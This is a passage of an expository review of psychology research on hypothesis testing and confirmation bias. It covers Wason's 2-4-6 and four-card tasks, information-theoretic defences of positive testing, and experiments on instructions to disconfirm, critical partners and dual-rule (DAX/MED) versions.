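Klayman and Ha consider someone testing whether one hypothesis is correct. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, ask how someone should search for the true rule among many, most of which she hasn't yet thought of. They treat Wason's task as a version of twenty questions. The best question is one to which half of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes", because either answer then eliminates half of them. Each answer therefore provides one bit of information, and seven such questions are enough to find one rule among 128.

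To choose questions this way, she would need to have all 128 rules in mind. Suppose she has thought of only seven, and each of the 128 fits a fifth of the possible examples. Navarro and Perfors call such rules sparse because each fits fewer than half of the examples. An example that fits none of her seven will fit about 24 of the 128 rules, and one that fits all seven will fit about 31. Both are well short of the ideal 64, but the positive test is closer and yields about 0.80 bits of information, compared with 0.70 for the negative test. A "no" to the positive test also rules out all seven of her own ideas, while a "no" to the negative test rules out none of them.

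In *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, Perfors and Navarro (2009) simulated a game with these numbers and 50 possible questions. Positive testers eliminated rules faster than negative testers and were far more likely to have found the true one after a given number of questions. But the advantage depends on how many hypotheses the tester has. If she has thought of only one of the 128 rules, the same arithmetic gives 0.73 bits for a positive test and 0.72 for a negative one. Many people approach Wason's task with a single hypothesis, and for them this argument gives hardly any reason to prefer either kind of test.

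Perfors and Navarro tested whether people's hypotheses are actually sparse by asking 16 people to list rules that might pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. "Even numbers" and "odd numbers" were popular exceptions. This preference isn't logically necessary, since every sparse rule has a non-sparse opposite, such as "not a prime number". Navarro and Perfors attribute it to people liking categories whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders, because the members of a large group are seldom as alike as those of a small group can be. For example, mother, father, daughter and son make a good category, but all the other kinship terms together make a poor one.

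The benefit of positive testing disappears once the tester can list every remaining hypothesis, because she can then choose a test that splits the list in half. It may also disappear when she knows how the hypotheses are related. For example, people playing twenty questions often begin by asking whether the object is animal, vegetable or mineral, which divides the possibilities well without a list.

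Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, prove a stronger result for a narrower situation, in which each hypothesis makes exactly one prediction about the next event in a sequence. Here testing the prediction of the most probable hypothesis gives both the most information and the best chance of falsifying that hypothesis. For example, suppose that each hypothesis predicts a different next number, and a person gives 50% to 8, 30% to 10 and 20% to 12. If she asks whether it is 8, there is a 50% chance that the answer will refute her favourite. If she asks whether it is 10, only a "yes" will refute her favourite, and the chance of that is 30%. No single rival can be more probable than all the rivals together, so asking about another number can never give a better chance of refuting the favourite.

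The proof assumes that people predict events in line with Bayes's rule and test the hypothesis they think most probable. It doesn't justify how Wason's students tested their hypotheses, because "numbers rising by two" fits any number of triples and so doesn't predict a particular one.

### Information gain in the four-card selection task

Wason's selection task, devised in 1966, is another well-known test of whether people look for falsifying results. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They choose the cards they would have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break this rule, so the correct choice is A and 7. In early experiments, 4% of people chose this pair, 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone.

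Klayman and Ha think people do this out of a good habit that doesn't suit this task. Turning over the A is a positive test, and turning over the 2 starts from a case known to have the property, as the woman did when she looked back at the days when she was ill. But the rule doesn't cover consonants, so a 2 with a K on the back doesn't break it. People do much better when the context makes it clear which error matters. If the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, they are much more likely to check the beer drinkers and the people under 19.

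Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argue that the usual choice may not be a mistake. In their model, a participant wants to know whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated. She chooses the cards she expects to reduce her uncertainty most, measured in bits. If she initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, she has one bit of uncertainty to remove.

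Suppose that one card in ten has a vowel, and that one in ten of the cards without a vowel has an even number. The A is certain to have an even number on the back if the rule holds, but has only a one in ten chance if letters and numbers are unrelated. She therefore has a 55% chance of finding an even number, which would make her 91% sure of the rule, and a 45% chance of finding an odd one, which would refute it. The expected information gain is 0.76 bits. The 2 can't refute the rule, but it can provide evidence, because the chance of a vowel on the back is 53% if the rule holds and 10% if it doesn't. The 7 could refute the rule, but she has only a 5% chance of finding a vowel there.

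The table compares these gains with those when both properties are common, each with a probability of one half instead of one tenth. The shares are Oaksford and Chater's averages across 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants in total.

| Card | Can it refute the rule? | Share who chose it | Expected gain, rare properties (bits) | Expected gain, common properties (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
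| A | Yes | 89% | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | No | 62% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | Yes | 25% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | No | 16% | 0 | 0 |

When the properties are rare, the cards' gains rank in the same order as people's choices. When they are common, the two best cards are the ones Popper's logic recommends. Oaksford and Chater use the example of the belief that eating tripe makes people sick. Since few people eat tripe and few are sick at any given time, someone who picks a healthy person and asks whether he has eaten tripe will almost always hear "no" and learn very little.

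This is a good defence of how people might investigate tripe, but a weaker one of their card choices. Five of the 26 letters are vowels and half of all whole numbers are even. With those frequencies, the model gives a gain of 0.10 bits for the 7 and only 0.02 for the 2, so participants ought to prefer the 7. Oaksford and Chater have to assume that people treat the properties as rare by default, because causes and effects in everyday life usually are. The model also treats the cards as evidence about a wider population. If the rule concerns only the four cards on the table, turning over the A and the 7 shows for certain whether it is true, and the 2 adds nothing.

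### When favouring one's own view lowers error

All these models assume that people weigh the result of a test correctly. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie emphasizes that a lopsided choice of tests wastes effort but needn't make anyone overconfident. He illustrates this with a planet that has equal numbers of two kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos. Among Gloms, 10% wear hula hoops and 90% gurgle a lot, while half of Fizos wear hula hoops and half gurgle a lot. Someone who thinks that a creature is a Glom will tend to ask about gurgling, because she expects a "yes". She loses nothing by this, since either question will leave her 64% sure that it's a Glom if she gets the answer she expects and 17% sure if she doesn't.

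Deliberately giving less weight to unwelcome results is harder to justify. A person who applies Bayes's rule perfectly can't expect to be right more often by departing from it. In the models where such a bias helps, it makes up for some other weakness or helps a group learn.

Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, consider a learner whose choices are noisy, so she sometimes picks the option she thinks is worse. If two slot machines pay out 60% and 40% of the time, an unbiased learner who sees the results of both will come to estimate their values at about 0.60 and 0.40. A biased learner might learn three times as fast from results that support her choice, namely wins on the machine she plays and losses on the one she passes up. If she has settled on the better machine, her estimate *Q* of its value will level off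 when 0.6 × 3 × (1 − *Q*) = 0.4 × *Q*, at about 0.82, and her estimate for the other machine will fall to about 0.18. Both estimates are wrong, but the gap between them is 0.64 instead of 0.20, so random noise is less likely to make her pick the worse machine.

Such a learner is badly calibrated but may earn more. The wider gap between her estimates would gain her nothing if she always played the machine with the higher estimate, without any noise. If she settles on the worse machine first, the same calculation gives 0.67 for the worse machine and 0.33 for the better one, and she may stay with her mistake for a long time. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) note in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that the benefit in models of this kind also depends on how rewards are distributed, and that people don't always adjust their bias accordingly.

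In simulations by Rollwage and Fleming (2021), reported in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, agents that discount contrary evidence do better than unbiased agents if the biased agents' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. These agents mostly ignore contrary evidence when it is misleading, and remain open to it when they have made a mistake. If they are just as confident when they are wrong, they dismiss evidence that could correct them.

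When some members of a group resist changing their minds, the group is less likely to abandon a good option too early. Suppose that doctors compare an established treatment, which they know works half the time, with a new one that works 60% of the time. The new treatment has a 17% chance of succeeding with four or fewer of its first ten patients. If everyone then abandons it, nobody will collect the data that would show the mistake. A few doctors who discount the early results will keep testing it. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, found that a moderate bias often improved learning in simulated networks, but that a stronger one could harm it. Brody and colleagues cite a similar result by Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in which the benefit to the group depended on how scarce resources were. These models assume that members share their results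 and that enough of them can still change their minds.

The model that Brody and colleagues propose themselves returns to the choice of evidence. Their agent weighs every report correctly, but can choose its source from a continuous range, like newspapers with different editorial slants. If she thinks two hypotheses equally likely, the source that minimizes her chance of error is neutral. As she comes to favour one of them, the best source leans further towards it. If she starts with probability *p* for one hypothesis and always chooses the best source, her chance of error after *n* reports is

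½ [1 − √(1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) cos²ⁿ(δ/2))]

where δ is an angle that measures how different the two hypotheses are. With the 45° that the paper uses as an example, someone who is 70% sure would cut her chance of error from 30% to 23% with one report and to 4.5% with ten. She would also need to remember only the latest report, because her earlier ones have already shaped her choice of source.

The derivation assumes that the sources have no joint probability distribution, meaning that no single set of probabilities covers every combination of what they might report, so the order in which the agent consults them affects her conclusion. Brody and colleagues borrow the mathematics from quantum theory but don't suppose that anything physically quantum happens in the brain. They compare the rapid fall in error with the result of repeatedly consulting one fixed source, but that source is very weak,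 with a 58% chance of a positive report under one hypothesis and 47% under the other. A neutral source does much better. In the 45° example, an agent who starts at 50% and consults the neutral source nine times has an 11% chance of error, compared with 6.4% if she chooses the best source each time.

A friendly source can also be the better choice under ordinary probability. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that energy prices will rise. One newspaper shares her view, and predicts a rise with probability 0.95 if prices are going to rise and 0.60 if they aren't. Another leans the opposite way, and the same two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.05. If the friendly paper predicts a fall, her confidence in a rise should drop to 23%, because that paper rarely predicts a fall when prices are going to rise. Reading it reduces her chance of error from 30% to 21.5%. The hostile paper often predicts a fall even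 when prices are going to rise, so she should still be 60% sure of a rise after it predicts a fall. Reading it therefore never changes her mind, and her chance of error stays at 30%.

The friendly newspaper helps the reader only if it sometimes prints unwelcome news and she believes that news. If the editor suppressed every prediction of a fall, she would be wrong 30% of the time, the same as if she had read nothing. Brody and colleagues likewise assume that every source is genuine, and warn that someone who seeks out agreeable sources is easy to deceive.

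## Rule-discovery experiments that tell people to disconfirm

Telling people to look for falsifying results should help on Wason's task if it helps anywhere, because most guesses there are too narrow and only negative tests can expose them. We can't tell from Wason's own figures whether it does, because his students chose their own strategies. Later researchers randomly assigned people to instructions to confirm their guesses, to disconfirm them or, often, to follow no particular strategy, and then compared how many found the rule.

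### Instructions with and without feedback on guesses

Ryan Tweney and colleagues published the best-known early attempt in 1980. Their instructions used the example of someone whose hypothesis is "three equal numbers", and had two versions, both quoted in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). The confirming version says that if 8-8-8 fitted the rule, it would support the hypothesis. The disconfirming version says that if 5-7-9 fitted, the hypothesis would be wrong, and recommends testing triples "that you don't think will fit the rule". People readily adopted the disconfirming strategy, but they didn't discover the rule any more efficiently.

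Perhaps the advice came too early, since people with a new hypothesis may need to find out whether it works at all before they try to disprove it. In another experiment, Tweney and colleagues therefore let people develop a strongly held hypothesis from confirming results before introducing the idea of disconfirming it. This didn't make them more efficient either.

One reason may be that a few negative tests often aren't enough. If someone guesses "numbers rising by two" and picks negative tests at random from the numbers 1 to 100, each test has about a 16% chance of refuting her guess. The chance that she still hasn't found her mistake is 59% after three tests and 24% after eight. Even when a test refutes her guess, she still has to think of a better one. Farris and Revlin suggested in 1989 that people may fail to benefit from negative tests because they don't consider alternative hypotheses.

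Gorman and Gorman had more success in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984). People worked alone on the standard task. One group was told to disconfirm, another was told to confirm, and a third was told nothing about strategy. The disconfirmers solved the problem significantly more often than either other group, and they sought and obtained more falsifying information. Some later accounts give a different impression. Freedman's *Scientific Induction* (1992), for example, cites this experiment alongside Tweney's as evidence that people are often unable to benefit from negative tests, although the disconfirmers in this experiment did benefit.

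The instructions probably don't explain why the two teams got different results, since Branchini and colleagues describe what Gorman and Gorman told people by quoting Tweney's wording. Gorman and Gorman stress a difference in feedback. They didn't tell anyone whether a guess at the rule was right until the experiment was over. In the usual procedure, people who announce a wrong rule find out at once and can try again, so the experimenter refutes their hypothesis for them. In Wason's experiment, the share of students who had found the rule rose from 21% at the first announcement to 55% at the second. This feedback can help people who have run only confirming tests find the rule anyway, which makes the benefit of a better strategy harder to detect.

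The version without feedback is also closer to most uses of the advice. For example, nobody will tell the woman who blames milk for her stomach trouble whether she is right. But Gorman and Gorman based their explanation on a comparison with other researchers' experiments, which may have differed in ways besides feedback. They didn't themselves compare people who received feedback with people who didn't.

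### Groups playing a card game

Withholding feedback on people's guesses about the rule isn't enough to make the instruction to disconfirm work. In *How Communication and Confirmatory Strategies Affect the Search for Truth*, Gorman (1981) also withheld this feedback until the end, and found no benefit from the instruction. He used New Eleusis, a card game in which the dealer invents a secret rule about which cards may follow which. Players try to work out the rule by playing cards, and the dealer tells them whether each card is right or wrong.

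The participants were 160 psychology students in 40 groups of four. Half the groups discussed their ideas, while in the other half the members took turns to play but kept their guesses to themselves. Each group faced four rules, including "the next card must be one higher or lower" and "odd and even cards must alternate". Gorman told half the groups to play cards they were sure would be right, and the rest to look carefully at their earlier mistakes and play cards they were sure would be wrong. The second instruction should have helped, because a sequence that goes up or down by one satisfies all four rules, so a group that played only such cards could never tell the rules apart.

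At least one member found the rule in 62 of 80 attempts by the disconfirming groups and 60 of 80 by the confirming groups. The disconfirming groups tried to follow their instructions, but only about 20 of the 60 cards they played were wrong, compared with 18 for the confirming groups. Groups that played more wrong cards were hardly any more successful.

Gorman thought the confirmers had been lucky. Each player started with only 13 cards, so eventually somebody had no card that fitted the group's theory and had to play one that didn't. For example, a group might be going up and down by ones until a player had to put a queen on a three. The queen counts as 12, so it was correct under the odd-even rule, and the group learned by accident that its theory was too narrow. Groups also had to play all 60 cards even if they thought they already knew the rule, which made such accidents more likely.

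In a follow-up study, Gorman, Gorman and colleagues (1984) gave every player a full deck, replaced each card after it was played, and let groups stop as soon as they felt sure. All the groups could discuss their ideas. Some were given a combined strategy, which was to play right cards until they had a guess and then test it with wrong ones. The last column below shows the success rates reported in *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving*, and the middle column shows the rates for the groups in the earlier study that could discuss their ideas.

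| Instruction | Rules solved with limited hands and 60 compulsory cards | Rules solved with full decks and freedom to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disconfirm | 75% | 72% |
| Confirm | 83% | 25% |
| Confirm, then disconfirm | Not tested | 50% |

The disconfirmers did about as well in both studies, but the confirmers, who had done well when the game forced them to try a variety of cards, did badly when they could choose for themselves. In Gorman's preliminary count, five of the eight confirming groups solved none of the four rules, and the groups that followed their instructions most closely did worst. They often played a short run of right cards and then stopped, thinking they had found the rule. They therefore reached the wrong conclusion and were too confident in it.

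Both studies told the comparison groups to do something else, so they don't show how much better the disconfirmers did than people left to themselves. Part of the gap between 72% and 25% may exist because the instruction to confirm made people do worse. However, Gorman and colleagues also gave the 2-4-6 task to individuals, some of whom were given no strategy, and the disconfirmers were again significantly more successful.

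### A broader rule and a critical partner

The instruction to disconfirm failed when the rule was harder. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987) replaced the rule "ascending numbers" with "three different numbers". People told to disconfirm proposed more triples that conflicted with their hypotheses, but they couldn't obtain the disconfirming information they needed. They had no statistically significant advantage over people told to confirm or people given no strategy.

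This rule is hard to find because about 97% of the million possible triples of numbers from 1 to 100 consist of three different numbers. Almost any negative test will refute "numbers rising by two", and a few more will refute "ascending numbers". But someone who keeps trying varied triples and hearing "yes" may conclude that any three numbers will do. That guess is slightly too broad, and only a positive test, such as 4-4-7, can expose the error, because every triple fits the guess. If she picked triples at random, she would need about 34, on average, to get a "no".

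Freedman used the same rule with 120 students, who worked alone or in groups. The individuals and groups that found the rule heard "no" 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.12 times for those that failed. The successful ones also made more negative tests, about nine compared with six. These results compare people who succeeded with people who failed, so they have the same weakness as Wason's. But they suggest that negative tests were useful on this task when they helped people find where the rule stopped applying.

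A University of Maine dissertation, *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), compares telling people to disconfirm with other ways of making them more critical. Participants tried to discover rules about sequences of cards. Some were told to disconfirm their hypotheses, some to think of several hypotheses, and some to do both. Others worked with a partner, or "kibitzer", whose job was to disprove their ideas. A control group received no strategy.

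Telling people to disconfirm reduced the share of confirming cards they played, but on its own it didn't lead them to discover significantly more rules than the control group. They did discover significantly more if they also had to think of several hypotheses, or if they had a critical partner. Thinking of several hypotheses didn't help significantly without the instruction to disconfirm. This fits the explanation that people need both a reason to give up their current guess and another guess to replace it.

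In the dissertation's other experiment, everyone had a partner, including the control group, so the presence of another person couldn't explain the results. People given instructions to disconfirm, a critical partner, or both discovered more rules than the control group, and these three groups did about equally well. The instruction alone therefore helped in this experiment but didn't produce a significant benefit in the other. Its effect may be real but modest, or it may depend on having a partner.

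Critical partners more than doubled the rate of discovery in both experiments. They seem to have helped by playing more informative cards, and perhaps also by making participants less confident in their hypotheses. Unlike someone told to disconfirm her own hypothesis, a partner doesn't have to attack an idea she believes.

### Whether people can try to refute their best guess

Fenna Poletiek's 1996 experiment tested whether people can follow an instruction to disconfirm at all. She gave people the standard 2-4-6 task, had them write down their best guess at the rule, and told them either to test it, to confirm it, or to test it in a way that would get it rejected. She also recorded what answer they expected for each triple. *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test* (Cowley-Cunningham, 2015) points out that earlier studies of such instructions had not recorded these expectations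 and had simply treated negative tests as attempts to falsify.

Even people told to get their hypothesis rejected expected 86% of their tests to support it (54% negative and 32% positive). Poletiek concluded that people experience falsification as an impossible strategy. They choose a triple that doesn't match their hypothesis because the instruction seems to require it, but they still expect the hypothesis to hold.

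A confident person should expect this because, if the answers are reliable, a falsifying result can occur only if her guess is wrong. If she is 70% sure of her guess, she must give a falsifying result a probability of 30% or less, whichever triple she tests. She could expect a refutation only if she was less than 50% sure, which is possible even for her best guess, because it may be only the most likely of many. For example, she might give "even numbers rising by two" a 20% chance and think that 1-4-9 would fit three-quarters of the alternatives, weighted by their probability. She should then expect a "yes", which would refute her guess, with probability 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%.

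So Poletiek's result shows that people seldom expect to be refuted, but they may still be able to look for their mistakes. A careful tester can look for an error without expecting to find one. Tweney asked for much the same attitude by telling people to try triples that they did not think would fit, and Gorman told card players to play cards they were sure would be wrong. By Poletiek's classification, anyone who faithfully followed either instruction was trying to confirm.

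People can follow these instructions and still choose tests that are unlikely to expose an error, such as 6-4-2 on Wason's task. As Vallee-Tourangeau and New argue, intending to disconfirm isn't enough, because some negative tests are much more informative than others.

Cowley-Cunningham also argues that Poletiek gave people too little opportunity to falsify. Each of the 94 participants proposed only three triples, and the statistical analysis used only the first. In other studies, people tended to start making negative tests later than that. This is a fair objection to the claim that falsification is impossible, but not to the finding that the instruction didn't produce it straight away.

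People find it easier to seek falsification when the hypothesis is somebody else's. In Kareev and Halberstadt's *Evaluating Negative Tests and Refutations in a Rule Discovery Task* (1993), 160 students judged tests that another person might make. Cowley and Byrne cite this work as evidence that people can appreciate the value of a falsifying test. To see whether people can also produce such tests, Cowley and Byrne asked 64 people to test the hypothesis of an imaginary participant called Peter. When Peter's guess was "even numbers ascending in twos" and people knew that the real rule was "ascending numbers", 90% of their tests were negative tests that they expected to refute his guess, compared with 22% when they didn't know the real rule. This shows that people understand how to refute a hypothesis, but those who mostly did so already knew that Peter's was false.

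A second experiment is closer to the problem of testing one's own beliefs. Cowley and Byrne gave 32 people the same incorrect hypothesis without revealing the rule, telling half that it was Peter's and half that it was their own. Of the tests of Peter's hypothesis, 32% were negative tests intended to refute it, compared with 7% of the tests of people's "own", but this difference was not statistically reliable. There was a clearer difference in their conclusions, as ten of the 16 people testing Peter's hypothesis rejected it, compared with four of the 16 testing their "own".

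Nobody in this experiment had thought of the hypothesis themselves, so the label alone seems to have made people slower to give it up. They may have felt loyalty to an idea they had been told was theirs. Or they may have assumed that the experimenter was more likely to give Peter a wrong hypothesis, and so had reason to expect a refutation. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either would help to explain why a critical partner was so useful to the card players in Maine.

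### When the bare instruction helps

Telling people to disconfirm seems most useful when they would otherwise run a few similar tests, get the answers they expect and stop. On Wason's task, people without a strategy resemble people trying to confirm. In Poletiek's experiment, 86% of the tests by people told only to test their guess were positive tests that they expected to succeed, compared with 80% among people told to confirm it. If the instruction to disconfirm makes such people try something different, it can expose an error they would have missed.

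But people gain little from the instruction if something else already exposes their errors, as the experimenter's feedback may have done in Tweney's studies and the limited hands did in Gorman's card game. They also gain little if they can't find a test that would reveal their error, as with "three different numbers". And they need to trust the feedback. In *How the possibility of error affects falsification*, groups that knew some of it might be wrong did no better when told to disconfirm.

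Researchers mostly proposed these conditions after seeing the results, and few of the experiments varied one condition while keeping the others the same. The evidence that the instruction can work is therefore stronger than the evidence about when it will. The evidence also comes from tasks with a definite rule and, in most cases, a truthful experimenter, where a single well-chosen triple can refute a guess. The woman who blames milk has no such experimenter, and if she felt fine one afternoon after drinking a glass, she would still have some reason to suspect it.

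## Rule-discovery experiments that supply a rival hypothesis

A person who has refuted "numbers rising by two" still has to think of "ascending numbers", and telling her to disconfirm doesn't help her do that. After instructions to disconfirm had failed, Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried two other approaches. They taught people to use several hypotheses at each step, as in Platt's strong inference, and this made them worse at finding the rule. In another experiment, they asked people to look for two related rules instead of one, and people did much better.

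The extra hypotheses may have been too similar to the original one. The triple 8-10-12 fits "even numbers rising by two", "numbers rising by two" and "the middle number is the mean of the other two", so a "yes" eliminates none of them. Someone who thinks to test 3-5-7 and 2-5-8 can eliminate the first two, but the remaining guess is still too narrow. Rival hypotheses are of little use unless one of them is close to the true rule, and they give her more to keep track of.

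### Looking for two rules at once

In the two-rule version, the experimenter has rules called DAX and MED in mind and gives 2-4-6 as an example of a DAX triple. The DAX rule is "ascending numbers", and MED covers every other triple. After each triple, the experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". These answers carry the same information, and anyone who knows one rule can work out the other. Yet *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006) reports that success rises from about 20% to over 60%.

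Suppose someone thinks that DAX triples rise by equal steps. After a few successful tests, she guesses that MED triples rise by unequal steps and tries 1-4-9. She expects to hear "MED" but hears "DAX", so both guesses are wrong. The triple was a positive test of her MED guess and a negative test of her DAX guess. No positive test of her DAX guess could have refuted it. Wharton, Cheng and Wickens proposed this explanation in 1993.

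People produce more MED triples in this version, but Vallee-Tourangeau and New argue that they are trying to find out what MED triples have in common, not to disconfirm their guesses about DAX. They test both rules positively, so the two-rule version works without requiring them to give up their usual strategy. If a guess about DAX is too narrow, then "everything else" is too broad a guess about MED, and positive tests can show that a guess is too broad.

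A guess about MED commits people to a prediction about triples that their DAX guess excludes. It isn't strictly a rival hypothesis, though, because it doesn't offer another explanation of why 2-4-6 is a DAX triple. The woman who blames milk could do something similar by asking what the meals that leave her well have in common. If she guesses that they are the meals without milk, she might test this with a black coffee, and learn something if it makes her ill.

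The two-rule version also helped with the harder rule "three different numbers", where telling people to disconfirm had not significantly helped. In a second experiment, Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987) told some people they were looking for two rules, DAX and MED. Triples with three different numbers were DAX, and triples with at least two numbers the same were MED. In this group 88% found the rule, compared with 21% of a control group. Looking for examples of MED triples forced people to test the limits of the DAX rule.

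In the standard task, participants who hear "yes" to every triple may conclude that any three numbers fit the rule. In the two-rule version they also have to describe the MED triples, so if they have heard only "DAX" they know they haven't finished and have a reason to try something odd, like 5-5-5. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning that another kind of triple exists. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know whether their rule has exceptions.

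One simpler explanation for why looking for two rules helps is that people usually try more triples when they do, and more triples can help. In an experiment by Klayman and Ha, described in Gale and Ball's (2005) *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, people gave their best guess after 6, 12 and 18 triples, and more of them were right each time. But in two other experiments, the two-rule version helped even though everyone had to try the same number of triples.

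Perhaps people pay too little attention to a "no", and "MED" sounds more like information. Tweney and colleagues suggested that results people had previously seen as mere errors could now tell them about another rule. Ball and Gale tested whether the labels mattered by calling the two kinds of triple "fits" and "does not fit" for some participants. These participants also did better than people looking for a single rule, so the names DAX and MED aren't essential. The two rules also don't have to cover every case together. In an experiment that Vallee-Tourangeau and New describe, people did just as well when the experimenter said that a triple could be DAX, MED or neither.

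### A contrast in the right feature

Having two rules to find doesn't help much if the example of the other rule is misleading. Gale and Ball gave the two-rule version to 43 first-year psychology students, all of whom saw 2-4-6 as an example of a DAX triple. For the MED example, some saw 6-4-2 and the others saw 4-4-4. Each student tried exactly ten triples and then guessed the rules once. In a follow-up, another 22 students saw 9-8-1 as the MED example.

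| Example of a MED triple | How it differs from 2-4-6 | Found the DAX rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6-4-2 | Descends | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| 4-4-4 | All the numbers are the same | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 9-8-1 | Descends, has odd numbers, has unequal steps | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The students who saw 4-4-4 did no better than people usually do when they look for only one rule. Some of them announced that DAX triples were "three different numbers", which is what comparing 2-4-6 with 4-4-4 suggests. 9-8-1 differs from 2-4-6 in the relevant way, since it descends, but it also differs in several irrelevant ways, and students couldn't tell which difference made it a MED triple.

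According to Gale and Ball (2012), in *Contrast class cues and performance facilitation in a hypothesis-testing task*, a further experiment ruled out the possibility that people who see that 2-4-6 is DAX and 6-4-2 is MED simply write down "ascending" and "descending" without testing anything. Even so, an experimenter who chooses 6-4-2 has already picked out the feature that matters, and people investigating a real question have to find it for themselves.

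In the 2005 experiment, none of the ten students who failed to try a descending triple found the rule, while 21 of the 33 who tried one did. The successful students tried more descending triples than the rest, 3.8 on average compared with 1.4, but differed little on other measures. Both groups tried about seven different types of triple, and the successful students heard "MED" slightly less often, 4.6 times in ten compared with 5.2. Gale and Ball (2009) also found that descending triples were the best predictor of success, although in that experiment participants also tried more varied triples in the versions of the task where more of them succeeded.

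Some students may have tried a descending triple because they already suspected that the numbers had to ascend. But that can't explain why students did so much better after seeing 6-4-2 than 4-4-4, because Gale and Ball assigned the two examples at random. All 23 students who saw 6-4-2 tried a descending triple of their own, compared with ten, or half, of those who saw 4-4-4. Four of those ten found the rule.

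A test can help people discover a rule without refuting their current guess, because it can suggest a better one. Descending triples may help in this way. If someone guesses "numbers rising by two" and tries 6-4-2, she gets the "no" that her guess predicts, so by the standards of falsification she has chosen a poor test. But the result draws her attention to the order of the numbers, which most people take for granted, and so may suggest the hypothesis "ascending numbers". She still needs a triple like 1-4-9 to show that the size of the steps doesn't matter.

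### Changing one feature at a time

Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, argue that many people who seem to be confirming their own hypothesis are reasoning from a rival one. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers" may temporarily assume that it is "odd numbers" instead. She then tries 3-5-7, which fits the rival. A "yes" shows that "even numbers" is wrong, while a "no" shows that "odd numbers" is wrong and leaves "even numbers" plausible. Farris and Revlin call this a counterfactual strategy.

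An experimenter who sees "odd numbers" recorded next to 3-5-7 may count this as confirmation, because the triple fits the hypothesis. One of Wason's successful students left a record of this kind when she switched from increases of two to increases of four. Farris and Revlin therefore examined both the triples and whether each new hypothesis was compatible with the earlier ones. They found that students used the counterfactual strategy when they had to think of hypotheses themselves, but consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it.

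In a 1994 paper on Wason's task, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater turned this idea into a repeated procedure. The tester starts with a guess, forms a rival that differs from it in one feature, and tests a triple that fits the rival. If the answer is "yes", both hypotheses are wrong, and she makes a new guess from what all the successful triples have in common. She repeats this until she is satisfied. The first two rows below follow the example Gale and Ball use to explain the procedure, and the last adds another step.

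| Current guess | Rival | Triple | Answer | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Odd numbers rising by two | 3-5-7 | Yes | Numbers rising by two |
| Numbers rising by two | Numbers falling by two | 6-4-2 | No | Numbers rising by two |
| Numbers rising by two | Numbers rising by unequal steps | 1-4-9 | Yes | Ascending numbers |

Each triple in the table is a positive test of the rival and a negative test of the current guess. In this model, people can keep running positive tests and still discover their mistakes, as long as they keep thinking of rivals. The rival should differ from the current guess in only one feature. A "no" to 6-4-2 shows that direction matters, but a "no" to 9-8-1 could be due to its direction, its odd numbers or its unequal steps. The woman who blames milk has the same problem if she compares a milky coffee with a large restaurant dinner. She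 would learn more by comparing the milky coffee with a black one.

A "yes", by contrast, shows that none of the features she changed is necessary. The triple 1-4-9 breaks both "even" and "rising by two", so a single "yes" rules out both as requirements. Changing several features at once is therefore a quick way to discover that a guess is too narrow, though it is a poor way to find the limits of the true rule.

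If everyone followed this procedure thoroughly, most people would solve the standard task. Oaksford and Chater acknowledge that the model needs more work, as do Gale and Ball. For example, it has to explain why people so rarely vary the order of the numbers. Gale and Ball cite experiments by Paolo Cherubini and colleagues, who found that people prefer hypotheses that preserve more of the information in the examples. "Numbers rising by two" describes 2-4-6 and 3-5-7 more fully than "ascending numbers" does. People may therefore see the order as part of a larger pattern rather than something they could change by itself.

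### Telling people to test opposites

In 2025, Branchini and colleagues tested whether people can find a useful contrast without an experimenter choosing it. They randomly assigned 180 people to three groups of 60. One group learned to name a property of 2-4-6, write down its opposite, and use the opposite to make a triple. For example, someone who noticed that the numbers were even might try odd ones. Another group learned to name a property and make a triple with that property. The control group received no advice. The training used a set of three shapes instead of numbers, so it didn't hint at the relevant property.

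Everyone worked on the standard one-rule task and could announce up to three rules, hearing each time whether they were right. Of the people who tested opposites, 78% found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of the control group, so listing the properties was not enough to improve success. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the only comparison group had no training, so the benefit of training in opposites could have come from looking more carefully at 2-4-6.

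The advantage came mainly at the first announcement, before anyone had heard that a guess was wrong. The people who tested opposites repeated themselves less, and they tried more descending triples, and earlier. They tried fewer triples before each announcement than the control group did, so the advantage can't have come from trying more. They made triples with unequal steps about as often as the other groups. Those of them who found the rule took longer than the successful people in the control group, perhaps because they had to write down each property and its opposite.

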